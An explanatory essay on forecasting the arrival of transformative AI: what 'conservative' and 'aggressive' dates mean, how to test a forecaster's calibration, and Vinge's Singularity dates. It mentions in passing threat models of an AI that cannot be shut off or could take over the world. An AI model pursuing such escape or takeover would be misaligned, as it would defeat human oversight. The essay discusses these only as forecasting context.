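# Can a forecast date for transformative AI be called conservative or aggressive on its own?

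## What a forecast date says, and what "conservative" can mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but many people have predicted a year, including computer scientists, heads of AI companies and professional forecasters. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline, and they tend to call an early date aggressive and a late one conservative.

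Suppose one person says 2029 and another says 2060. If "conservative" just means later, the person who says 2060 is the conservative one. But the word is also mild praise, because it suggests care and a margin for error. The year alone doesn't show whether either person has been careful, or even whether the two disagree. To tell, we would need to know things like how likely they think other years are, what exactly they expect to happen, what evidence they had, and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

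### One distribution, several dates

A forecaster who takes uncertainty seriously has a probability distribution, with a probability for every year. A single date summarises that distribution, and there are several ways to summarise it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a forecaster in 2026 spreads her probabilities over only seven years.

| Year of arrival | Chance of that year | Chance of arrival by then |
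|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% |
| 2031 | 10% | 40% |
| 2035 | 15% | 55% |
| 2040 | 15% | 70% |
| 2060 | 15% | 85% |
| 2080 | 15% | 100% |

Her most likely year, the mode, is 2029. Her median is 2035, where the running total of her probabilities first passes one half, so she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. Her mean, which she gets by multiplying each year by its probability and adding the results, is 2044. The distribution is skewed to the right because arrival cannot come before today but can come very late, and the late years make the mean later. The 2080 row alone accounts for about eight of the eighteen years between 2026 and her mean.

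She answers 2029 when asked for the most likely year, but may answer 2060 when asked for a year by which she is fairly sure transformative AI will have arrived, because she gives that an 85% chance. So the two people at the start could hold the same beliefs and be answering different questions.

In conversation, people seldom say which summary of their forecast they mean. Koby Lewis (2026), in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, discusses the common remark "I have a two-year AGI timeline". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, though definitions differ.) Lewis first took "two years" to be a mean, but that cannot be right for anyone who gives some chance to AGI never arriving, perhaps because a catastrophe comes first or because governments ban it permanently. The mean is infinite,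 however small that chance, if "never" is treated as an arrival date infinitely far off, and it is undefined if those cases are taken to have no arrival date.

One fix is the conditional mean, the average over only those cases in which AGI arrives. Oddly, it can move earlier when a forecaster becomes more doubtful that AGI will arrive. If the invented forecaster moves five of her fifteen points on 2080 to "never", her mode and median stay at 2029 and 2035, but her conditional mean falls from 2044 to 2042, because the average now gives less weight to 2080.

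The median does not have this problem unless the probability of "never" is more than half, in which case there is no median date. Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, since forecasting sites such as Metaculus and the large surveys of AI researchers define their dates that way. A commenter under the note replied that he usually thinks in terms of the mode, which tends to make timelines sound shorter.

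Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2028 as the mode but only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. He also suspects that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Neither the mode nor the median supports such a harsh reading, but press coverage of *AI 2027* encouraged it.

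A forecast must also specify the event it dates. Among the forecasts Ord compares, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Their dates differ partly because they disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are forecasting different events. Ord's own median of 2038 is for a third event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that has doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He also notes that an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already count as AGI, which would make every future date too late. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines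 go wrong* (2026), he lists using the same words for different events as one of fourteen common mistakes.

### Late, familiar or wide

Even when the distribution and the event are settled, "conservative" has at least five meanings, and people switch between them. A conservative date can be one that is later than other people's, close to what is familiar, in the middle of a wide range, given by someone who is slow to respond to evidence, or safe to plan by.

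People most often use "conservative" to compare a forecast with those of others. Ord uses the word this way in passing, when he writes that "more conservative voices" tend to dwell on the later years. He adds that much of the disagreement is about emphasis. One camp says AI could transform the world within a few years, which would matter enormously if it happened. The other says ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution. The invented forecaster could also join either camp, because she gives 30% to arrival by 2029, which is enough to worry about, and 60% to arrival after 2031.

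A forecast can also seem conservative because it describes a world much like the present one. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), Rob Bensinger, then of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would rather not call such predictions conservative, because the label confuses sounding normal with being robust to uncertainty. In a comment under the post, he distinguished conservatism in forecasting, which can mean being rigorous and circumspect, from "pseudo-conservatism", which assumes without argument that everything will stay normal and familiar indefinitely.

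Bensinger takes a side in the debate, since he thinks disaster from AI is very likely. His distinction is more useful than his suspicion of people who expect modest change. One of his commenters pointed out that these people may have reasons, such as that new technologies tend to level off and that predicted catastrophes have so far failed to arrive. These arguments aren't conclusive, but a forecaster who starts from them and arrives at 2060 is doing what Bensinger asks, while one who says 2060 because 2029 sounds like science fiction is not. Because both give the same year, an outsider has to ask for their reasoning to tell them apart.

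Scientists often use "conservative" in another sense, to describe an estimate with wide error bars. Ord argues that everyone should have wide error bars here, because well-informed people from several fields disagree, outsiders have no good way to tell who is most likely to be right, and many of these people have very broad distributions themselves. His own 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years.

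Caution of this kind does not push dates later. Compare two people whose median is 2060. One gives an 80% range of 2055 to 2065, the other a range of 2030 to 2150. The narrow range is the bolder claim because it leaves little chance of arrival in the next three decades, yet most people would call the person who gave it conservative. The person with the wide range has to give real weight to early arrival. Ord, for example, puts about a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI within five years and says he cannot rule out nine months. A range can also be so wide that it is uninformative, and the usual ways of scoring forecasts, which the next section covers, penalise that too.

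### Slow to move on evidence

Psychologists gave "conservatism" a technical meaning in the 1960s. Ward Edwards asked people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red chips and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, replacing each one before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Edwards asked how likely it was that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

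Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer. Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and each blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other. Four of the reds cancel the four blues, which leaves four reds. The odds are therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{4} = \tfrac{2401}{81} \approx 29.6 \text{ to } 1,$$

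or a probability of about 97%. Most people said something near 70%. That is the correct answer for somebody who has seen one surplus red chip rather than four.

In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards summed up many such experiments with the rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. They revised their opinions in an orderly way and in the right direction, but by too little. His main explanation was that they judged the evidence from each chip correctly but failed to combine it. Someone who finds each new AI result mildly surprising but never adds the surprises up could be making the same mistake.

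The finding has limits. In the earlier experiments in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), the shortfall shrank as each chip became less informative. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people make too little of strong evidence but too much of weak evidence. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) considers conservatism alongside an opposite bias, base-rate neglect, in which people give their earlier opinion too little weight and so move too far. Which bias is stronger varies from case to case. A forecaster who moves their date by ten years at every product launch is making the opposite error to the one Edwards described.

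None of this favours late dates over early ones. Someone who keeps forecasting 2029 after the evidence turns against that date is conservative in Edwards's sense, even though the date is very early. Conservatism of this kind is also much harder to prove outside the laboratory. The subjects in the chip experiment knew what was in the bags, so they could calculate how much weight to give each draw. To do the same for a new AI system, we would have to estimate how much more likely its results are if AGI is five years away than if it is thirty years away, and forecasters disagree about that.

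### Safe to plan by

Engineers apply "conservative" to assumptions, and in this use the word can mean the opposite. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) illustrated this with a toll bridge in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of how to make AI benevolent. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue conservatively assumes half as many drivers as expected, while someone designing the bridge conservatively assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Both assumptions are conservative because each errs on the side that is safe for its purpose.

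Yudkowsky then drew up a table of assumptions that counted as conservative in futurism and in the design of safe AI. The futurist assumes that an AI would need months or years to go from human level to well beyond it and that someone could always shut it off, while the designer assumes that it takes weeks or hours and that there is no second try. He argued that, because of the stakes, a small chance of an AI with power over everybody deserves more preparation than its probability alone would suggest. He also recognized that a designer can make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible.

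The same reasoning works for dates, and a little algebra makes it exact. Suppose a planner must pick a date to be ready by. Each year by which AI comes before that date costs an amount *a*, for being unprepared. Each year by which AI comes after it costs an amount *b*, for having got ready too soon. The expected cost is lowest when the chance of arrival by the chosen date equals

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

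Planners who share the invented forecaster's beliefs about AI should plan for different dates if they face different losses. If being unprepared is ten times as bad as being early, the fraction is 1/11, or about 9%, and the planner should aim for 2028. If the two are equally bad, the planner should aim for the forecaster's median, 2035. Suppose instead that a lender's loans pay off only once transformative AI exists, and that each year it arrives after the planned date costs the lender four times as much as each year it arrives before. The fraction is then 4/5, and the safe date is 2060.

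So a planning date is a poor guide to what the person giving it believes. An official who says "we should be ready by 2028" may well think transformative AI is unlikely to arrive by then. People ought to say whether they are giving a planning date or a forecast, though some don't. Yudkowsky drew this kind of distinction when he wrote that he pictured a very rapid takeoff because he thought it the most likely course, and not merely because it was the conservative assumption or the one with the highest stakes.

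A forecast can also damage reputations. Ord worries that if a named year passes without transformative AI, the public will dismiss both the people who named it and the wider community around them. A late date avoids that risk for decades, so a forecaster whose main fear is looking foolish in three years has a reason to say 2060, whatever the evidence.

A single date is not enough for most real decisions. In the interview, Ord imagines a town beside a volcano where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, because nobody can build defences in a year. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to finish them. Ord applies the same reasoning to his own work. He says a book needs about five years to have an effect, and a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives first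 leaves it with 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

### How the labels drift

"Conservative" most often means later than other people's dates, but this is also its least stable meaning, because other people change their minds. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wrote about this in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an April 2025 essay in her newsletter *Rising Tide*. She recalls that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, and people with long timelines replied that there was no sign of it coming in the next thirty or so. Saying that anything like human-level AI might appear in the first half of the century was then a bold claim. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

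By 2025 the meanings of "long" and "short" timelines had shifted. In Ord's summary of her argument, many staunch defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, as defenders of short timelines used to. He adds a chart from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours showing that, within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus went from about fifty years away to about five.

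A forecaster who gave 2036 as her median for human-level AI in 2016, and who gives the same year today, would have gone from aggressive to conservative without changing her date. In 2016 the date was twenty years away, at the outer edge of what counted as short. It is now ten years away, among the dates given by people with long timelines. She may have been slow to update, in the way Edwards measured, or she may have expected roughly the progress that followed and so had little reason to change her forecast. In either case, a planner mainly worried about being unprepared would want an earlier date than hers.

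Even today, whether a forecast date seems conservative or aggressive depends on who is judging it. A reader who commented on Toner's essay objected that long timelines have become short only among people in technology circles. He reported that two months earlier, someone had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them in their jobs. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes", so 2036 would still have seemed very early to them. The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, and added that people in technology might not know the latest physics.

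## How to measure whether a forecaster runs early or late

A forecaster's past dates offer a firmer standard than other people's opinions, because evidence can settle whether the events she forecasts tend to arrive later or sooner than she expected. She is early-leaning, or "aggressive" in this sense, if they tend to arrive later, and late-leaning, or "conservative", if they tend to arrive sooner.

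### Where the event lands in the forecast

The test uses the forecaster's whole distribution. Write F(t) for the probability she gave to an event happening by date t. The steps are then:

1. List her past forecasts, choosing them by when she made them and never by how they turned out.
2. For each event that has happened, find the date of arrival, t.
3. Read off F(t), the probability she had given to arrival by that date.
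4. See how these values spread out between 0 and 1.

Statisticians call F(t) the PIT (probability integral transform) value. The invented forecaster who spread her probabilities over seven years gave a 70% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2040, so if it arrives in 2040, her PIT value is 0.70. But her running total jumps from 55% to 70% in that year. For forecasts with jumps, *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, recommends a randomised version, here a number drawn at random from between 0.55 and 0.70. The jumps hardly matter for someone who gives a probability for every month or year.

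A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often things happen, so her PIT values spread evenly. When she gives an event a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date, it has a 10% chance of arriving by then, so in the long run a tenth of her values fall below 0.1. Another tenth fall between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1.

An early-leaning forecaster's values bunch near 1, because she put most of her probability on dates before the events happened. A late-leaning forecaster's values bunch near 0. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that either lean usually shows up as a triangle in a bar chart. Values bunched at both ends mean that the forecaster's ranges were too narrow, and values bunched in the middle mean that they were too wide. The test therefore separates a lean from overconfidence, which people easily confuse. A forecaster who gives every date "within a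 year either way" is badly overconfident, but leans in neither direction, if half of her events come long before the range and half long after it.

An even spread is necessary but not sufficient for ideal forecasting. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds of something like weather forecasting, with four forecasters. The first knew the state of the atmosphere and always gave exactly the right distribution. The second ignored it and gave the long-run average every time. The third blended the right distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. The fourth, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigned each forecast at random to one of three students. One student aimed too high, one aimed too low, and one gave too wide a range. All four forecasters produced nearly flat bar charts.

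Hamill's example of a forecaster whose errors cancel matters most for AI dates. Someone whose dates run early for robots and late for language models could pass the test overall. An analyst can guard against this by testing each kind of event separately, but that leaves fewer events in each test.

### How many events it takes

Suppose a forecaster gave distributions for ten events, all of which have now happened, and her PIT values are 0.22, 0.41, 0.56, 0.63, 0.71, 0.78, 0.84, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.97. Eight of the ten events came after her median. For a calibrated forecaster, each event is as likely to come after the median as before it, so chance alone does this well or better with probability

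$$\frac{45+10+1}{1024} \approx 5.5\%.$$

The three numbers in the numerator count the ways of getting eight, nine and ten events after the median. An analyst who would have been just as interested in a late lean should double the probability, to about 11%. This result is weak evidence of a lean.

Counting events on either side of the median ignores how far from it they fell. The ten values average 0.70. A calibrated forecaster's values would average 0.50, with a standard error of 0.09, and would average 0.70 or more only about 1.5% of the time. The full values are therefore stronger evidence than the count.

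The stronger version works only for people who stated full distributions. Many forecasters have given only a single year, and the result then depends on whether that year was their median, their mode or some other summary. The invented forecaster's most likely year was 2029, but she gave only a 30% chance of arrival by then. If she is calibrated and publishes many such dates, 70% of the events will come after them. An analyst who mistakes her modes for medians will wrongly conclude that she runs early.

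A real lean of that size, with 70% of events arriving after the median, is hard to detect. Researchers often ask for a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time, counting errors in both directions, and that catches a real effect 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of events is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3}}{0.7-0.5}\right)^{2} \approx 47.$$

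The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the rate of detection. A forecaster whose events come late 80% of the time needs about 20 events, while one at 60% needs about 194. With ten events, the same standard requires at least nine to fall on the same side of the median. A forecaster with a true rate of 70% meets it only about 15% of the time, so the test would usually miss her bias.

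### Why AI milestones count for fewer

These figures hold only if the events are independent, like coin tosses. AI milestones share causes, such as cheaper computing, larger budgets and methods that work on many tasks, so they are not independent. Someone who underrated neural networks in 2010 would probably have given dates that were too late for image recognition, machine translation and the board game Go. Those three misses would come from one mistake, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence that the forecaster runs late.

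A standard formula shows how much this costs. If every pair of *n* PIT values has correlation *r*, their average carries as much information as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent values. Take *r* = 0.3 as an illustration. Ten milestones then count for 2.7 independent ones, and forty-seven count for 3.2. However long the list gets, it never counts for more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

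People who forecast tomorrow's weather have less of this problem, because they see how today's forecast turned out before they make the next one. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that one-step-ahead forecasts have independent PIT values if they use all the available information. It tests for independence separately, because evenly spread values can still depend on one another over time. Someone who gave ten AI dates in 2010 got no feedback between the first and the tenth. One unexpected breakthrough could bring all ten events forward, and her values would then all be low even if no one could have forecast better.

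Adding different kinds of events helps more than adding similar ones, because ten dates for spaceflight and medicine would share fewer causes with her AI dates than another ten about language models would. But they would measure her lean on spaceflight and medicine, which might differ from her lean on AI.

### Scoring a whole forecast

PIT values show which way a forecaster errs but not how informative her forecasts are, so the person who always gave the long-run average could pass. Gneiting and colleagues recommend that forecasters make their distributions as narrow as they can while staying calibrated. A scoring rule can reward both calibration and narrowness.

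The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, list it among the proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score, using natural logarithms, is

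$$0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3\approx -0.61.$$

If she exaggerates and says 90%, her expected score falls to −0.76. Understating her belief would lower it too.

The log score of a date forecast depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the year of arrival. Of the two people whose median is 2060, one has an 80% range of 2055 to 2065 and the other has a range of 2030 to 2150. If the first spreads her 80% evenly, each year in her range gets about 7.3%. The second must put half of her 80% on the years from 2030 to 2060, and if she spreads that half evenly, each of those years gets about 1.3%. If transformative AI arrived in 2060, the narrow forecast would score about 1.7 points better, because it gave that year about 5.6 times as much probability. The rule therefore penalises a range that is too wide to be useful. If transformative AI arrived in 2040, the wide forecast would score better. It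 would have given that year about 3.6 times as much probability if the narrow forecaster had spread her earliest 10% evenly over the years from 2027 to 2054.

A forecaster can repeatedly see the consensus move towards him and still have a worse log score than the consensus. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, imagines ten questions on which the consensus says 90% and is well calibrated. One person says 99% on all of them, and nine of the ten events happen. He was closer than the consensus on those nine, and if the evidence came in gradually, he saw the consensus move towards him each time. His total log score is −4.70, worse than the consensus score of −3.25, because the rule penalises his one miss so heavily. Lewis makes the same point with another proper scoring rule, the Brier score.

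People who forecast early dates for AI before 2022 have since seen the crowd move towards their view. They may have been better forecasters, or they may have been overconfident in the direction that events then took. The same two explanations would apply to people who had held out for later dates if the crowd moved back towards those dates. Distinguishing skill from overconfidence requires the probabilities that each person gave at the time.

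### When the event has not happened

A forecast of transformative AI may stay unresolved for decades, but it carries some information before then. Suppose that in 2015 A gave a 50% chance to AGI by the end of 2025 and B gave 5%, and that AGI did not arrive. A had given 50% to that outcome and B had given 95%, so the evidence favours B by

$$\frac{0.95}{0.50}=1.9 \text{ to } 1.$$

Now that the event has failed to arrive, somebody who had found A and B equally credible should give B's view a probability of about 66%. This modest shift doesn't justify saying that A was wrong, because A gave arrival only an even chance. It would take five independent results like this one to favour B by more than 20 to 1. If A had given arrival a 90% chance, this result alone would favour B by 9.5 to 1.

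AGI arriving by 2025 would have been stronger evidence, favouring A by 10 to 1. B's lead could also be reversed. Suppose A had given an 8% chance of AGI arriving during 2028, and B had given 2%. If AGI arrives that year, the final comparison will favour A by 4 to 1. That ratio already accounts for AGI not having arrived by 2025.

The PIT test can also include unresolved forecasts. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, because they know only that those patients will die after the study's last day. The method in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) spreads each such case over the outcomes that remain possible, which *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) describes as splitting the patient evenly among the later probability intervals. If a forecaster gave a 60% chance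 that an AI milestone would happen by today and it hasn't, its eventual PIT value must lie between 0.6 and 1, so the analyst counts half an event between 0.6 and 0.8 and half between 0.8 and 1.

### Counting only the milestones already reached

Leaving out the unresolved cases can reverse the result. Suppose a calibrated forecaster listed twenty AI milestones in 2016 and gave each a 40% chance of arriving by 2026. Eight have arrived, as she expected. Her median for every milestone was later than 2026, so all eight came before her median, and counting only those eight would make her forecasts look too late.

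An analyst who looks only at the milestones reached will find that all eight arrived sooner than the forecaster predicted. If early and late arrivals were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, so he will conclude that her forecasts run late, although her probabilities were exactly right. The apparent bias disappears once he includes the twelve milestones not yet reached.

| PIT value | Milestones reached | Unresolved, shared out | Total |
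|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Sharing out the twelve cases this way assumes that she is calibrated about the years still to come, so those cases cannot be used to detect an error there. The method can still show whether she ran early or late over the years that have passed. If only two of the twenty milestones had arrived, the first two rows would hold one event each and the other three would hold six each, which is the pattern for a forecaster who runs early.

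A list of things that AI did sooner than experts expected makes the experts look late, because it leaves out the milestones that AI has yet to reach. Collections of failed predictions have the opposite bias, making forecasters look early by including forecasts whose date passed without the event and omitting those that came true.

Picking the forecaster after the results are in causes a similar problem. If twenty calibrated forecasters each predict ten events, and all 200 outcomes are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one forecaster will have eight or more events fall after the median. A critic looking for a reckless forecaster would probably find one, even though all twenty are calibrated.

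### When a forecaster changes the date

When a forecaster repeatedly moves a date in the same direction, people often treat it as a sign of bias. The principle behind this is sound but limited. A probability for a fixed event should not drift predictably on average. If a forecaster expects that next year she will, on average, give a higher probability to AGI by 2036, she should raise her probability now. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) bases its tests of rational belief on this property.

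The words "on average" matter because a probability can rise every day without any of the forecasts being mistaken. One of Augenblick and Rabin's examples is a politician who wins an election only if he gets through the remaining days without a gaffe. If he has three days left and an even chance of a gaffe on each, his chance of winning is 12.5%. After one clean day it is 25%, after two it is 50%, and after three he has won. The probability rises every day if the campaign succeeds, but on the first morning it was equally likely to rise to 25% or fall to zero, and the average of the two is 12.5%.

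The same thing happens in reverse with arrival dates. Suppose that each year, if transformative AI has not yet arrived, it has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving. The chance of arrival within ten years is 29.2%. If a year passes without it, the chance of arrival by the same deadline drops to 26.8%, and after five such years to 15.9%. Each fall is small and very likely, and it balances a small chance of a jump to 100%. To find a real error, we would have to average over many questions, including those in which the event happened.

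Gregory Lewis wrote his essay partly in reply to Yudkowsky, who had complained on Facebook of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis argues that good forecasts often move slowly in a predictable direction, even without a deadline. For example, someone who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election thinks he will probably win, so she also thinks the next piece of news will probably favour him. Good news might move her to 63% and bad news to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, her expected forecast is still 60%, but she will usually move up.

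A median date has even more freedom to move. With the constant 3.4% chance,

$$(1-0.034)^{20}\approx 0.50,$$

so the median is twenty years away. If a year passes without arrival, the same calculation applies from the new starting point, and the median is still twenty years away. A forecaster with this belief would have said 2026 in 2006 and would say 2046 now. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away fits her perfectly, and she need not have made any mistake. On her view there was a 25% chance that forty years would pass without arrival.

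The invented forecaster's median can move back by more years than have passed. In 2026, her median is 2035. If 2029 ends with no transformative AI, she must drop the 30% she gave to 2028 and 2029 and scale up the rest. Her median is then 2040, so it has moved five years in four, although she has learned nothing except that transformative AI has not arrived.

If nothing else changes, the passing of time can only leave a median where it is or push it later. A median that moves earlier must reflect something else, such as new evidence or a new argument. Time alone therefore cannot explain why the Metaculus forecast came so much closer within five years. The forecasters were responding to what they saw, but the movement doesn't show whether they responded by the right amount.

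A forecaster's mean date, unlike her median, should not drift on average. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of stated means can be the likely result of rational updating in some situation, because a tiny chance of an extreme value can balance large and frequent movement the other way. With AI, the extreme value could be an arrival date many centuries off. To judge the movements, we also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was, because the expected squared movement in her mean equals the expected fall in her variance. We can check this if she publishes a range with each new date.

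Probabilities for a yes-or-no question are easier to test because they must stay between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, total movement should average 0.25. They prove that it will exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their calculations suggest that the true 5% threshold is nearer 1.31. A swing of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04, so it would take 33 of them to reach even 1.31, and a single erratic series therefore seldom proves that a forecaster is irrational. A single series that hardly moves is even weaker evidence, because a rational forecaster waiting for a gaffe that never comes should move in tiny steps. This makes it very hard to show from one person's AGI forecasts that she has been slow to update, as Edwards's subjects were with the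 poker chips.

Pooling many questions gives the test more power. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014 by more than 3,000 people. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, so the typical fault was overreaction, the reverse of Edwards's conservatism. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. If AI forecasters share this tendency to overreact, some of the movement in their dates will be excessive, whether the dates are moving earlier or later.

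### Why nobody has a record on AGI

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Participants rated the importance of possible research questions from 1 to 5. How best to validate forecasts of AI progress ranked highest, with an average of 4.62, though only eight people rated it. The paper leaves open whether near-term progress can validate a long-term forecast before its outcome is known.

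In 2026, there was still no way to check a forecaster's calibration on AGI itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, explain that this is because AGI is a one-time event that has not happened. They add that most past predictions were informal, had vague targets and were not tracked. They also warn that a good record on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

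Three language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its human authors directed, reviewed and fact-checked the text. The report discloses this, and readers should check its claims against the sources it cites. These include a quotation from a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which says that expert predictions of AI dates look no different from those of non-experts or from failed past predictions. The argument about calibration needs no such check, because it follows from how PIT values work, and a PIT value can't be calculated without an arrival date.

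A forecaster who gave 90% to AGI by 2025 has done much worse than one who gave 5%, unless AGI is defined so that existing systems already qualify. Sarma and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that we cannot evaluate forecasters on their accuracy in predicting AGI. But the arrival of AGI would add only one PIT value to each forecaster's record, and all of those values would come from the same event.

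## Vinge, Yudkowsky and the early Singularity dates

Some forecasts of superhuman intelligence are old enough that most of the years they named have passed. The best known comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the term "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

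Vinge's dates were for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought would quickly lead to still greater intelligence and put the future beyond human prediction. He listed four ways it could happen. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks could do so together with their users. People could become so closely joined to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. Vinge thought improving on human intelligence was probably much easier than building it from scratch, so a person could agree with his dates while believing AGI was much further off.

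The event Vinge predicted is also harder to recognise than it sounds. He wrote in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, but he plainly didn't think the Singularity had happened. He gave no test for when a person and a computer together would become superhuman.

### A range without a probability

Vinge didn't say how surprised he would be. Some people are surprised by anything they gave less than a 1 in 5 chance, and others only by things they thought almost impossible. To see how much this matters, spread the probability inside his range evenly over its 26 years, from the start of 2005 to the end of 2030, and split the rest equally between earlier and later. If *p* is the probability inside the range, the chance he gave to 2026 ending without a Singularity is

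$$\frac{4}{26}\,p+\frac{1-p}{2}.$$

The table works this out for a confident Vinge, who puts 90% inside the range, and a hesitant one, who puts 60% there.

| Arrival | Confident (90% inside) | Hesitant (60% inside) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2005 | 5% | 20% |
| 2005 to 2026 | 76% | 51% |
| 2027 to 2030 | 14% | 9% |
| After 2030, or never | 5% | 20% |

The chance of no Singularity by the end of 2026 was 19% on the confident reading and 29% on the hesitant one, so its absence would not be a clear failure of either forecast. If 2026 ends without a Singularity, that will favour the hesitant forecast over the confident one by only about 1.6 to 1. If 2030 also ends without one, the ratio will be 4 to 1. The ratios compare how well the two forecasts fit events, so they cannot show which one Vinge held.

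In 1993 the two readings would have been hard to tell apart, because both have a median at the end of 2017, but they differ much more in what they imply after that date. If the Singularity has not arrived by the end of 2026, the confident Vinge would still give it a 73% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, while the hesitant Vinge would give it a 32% chance.

Vinge's reasoning contains conflicting hints. He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge thought that self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, because the software would take many false starts. Someone who believed this should have put a fair amount of probability on dates after 2030. But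 his other routes to the Singularity did not require a machine to match the brain, and they could have led there sooner.

Vinge also allowed that the Singularity might never happen, so an equal split between early and late is doubtful. If the hesitant Vinge put 10% on before 2005 and 30% on after 2030 or never, the chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2026 rises from 29% to 39%.

Ten years later, in comments from 2003 printed in a later edition of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge wrote that the range still seemed reasonable. He now thought the strongest argument against a Singularity was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise software on that scale. In his notes for a conference two years later, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he treated the Singularity as one scenario among several, including one in which hardware and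 software stop improving. Even with the same range, the hesitant Vinge had to revise his probabilities. Once 2005 began without a Singularity, he had to drop the 20% he had given to earlier years, which alone raised the probability inside his range from 60% to 75%.

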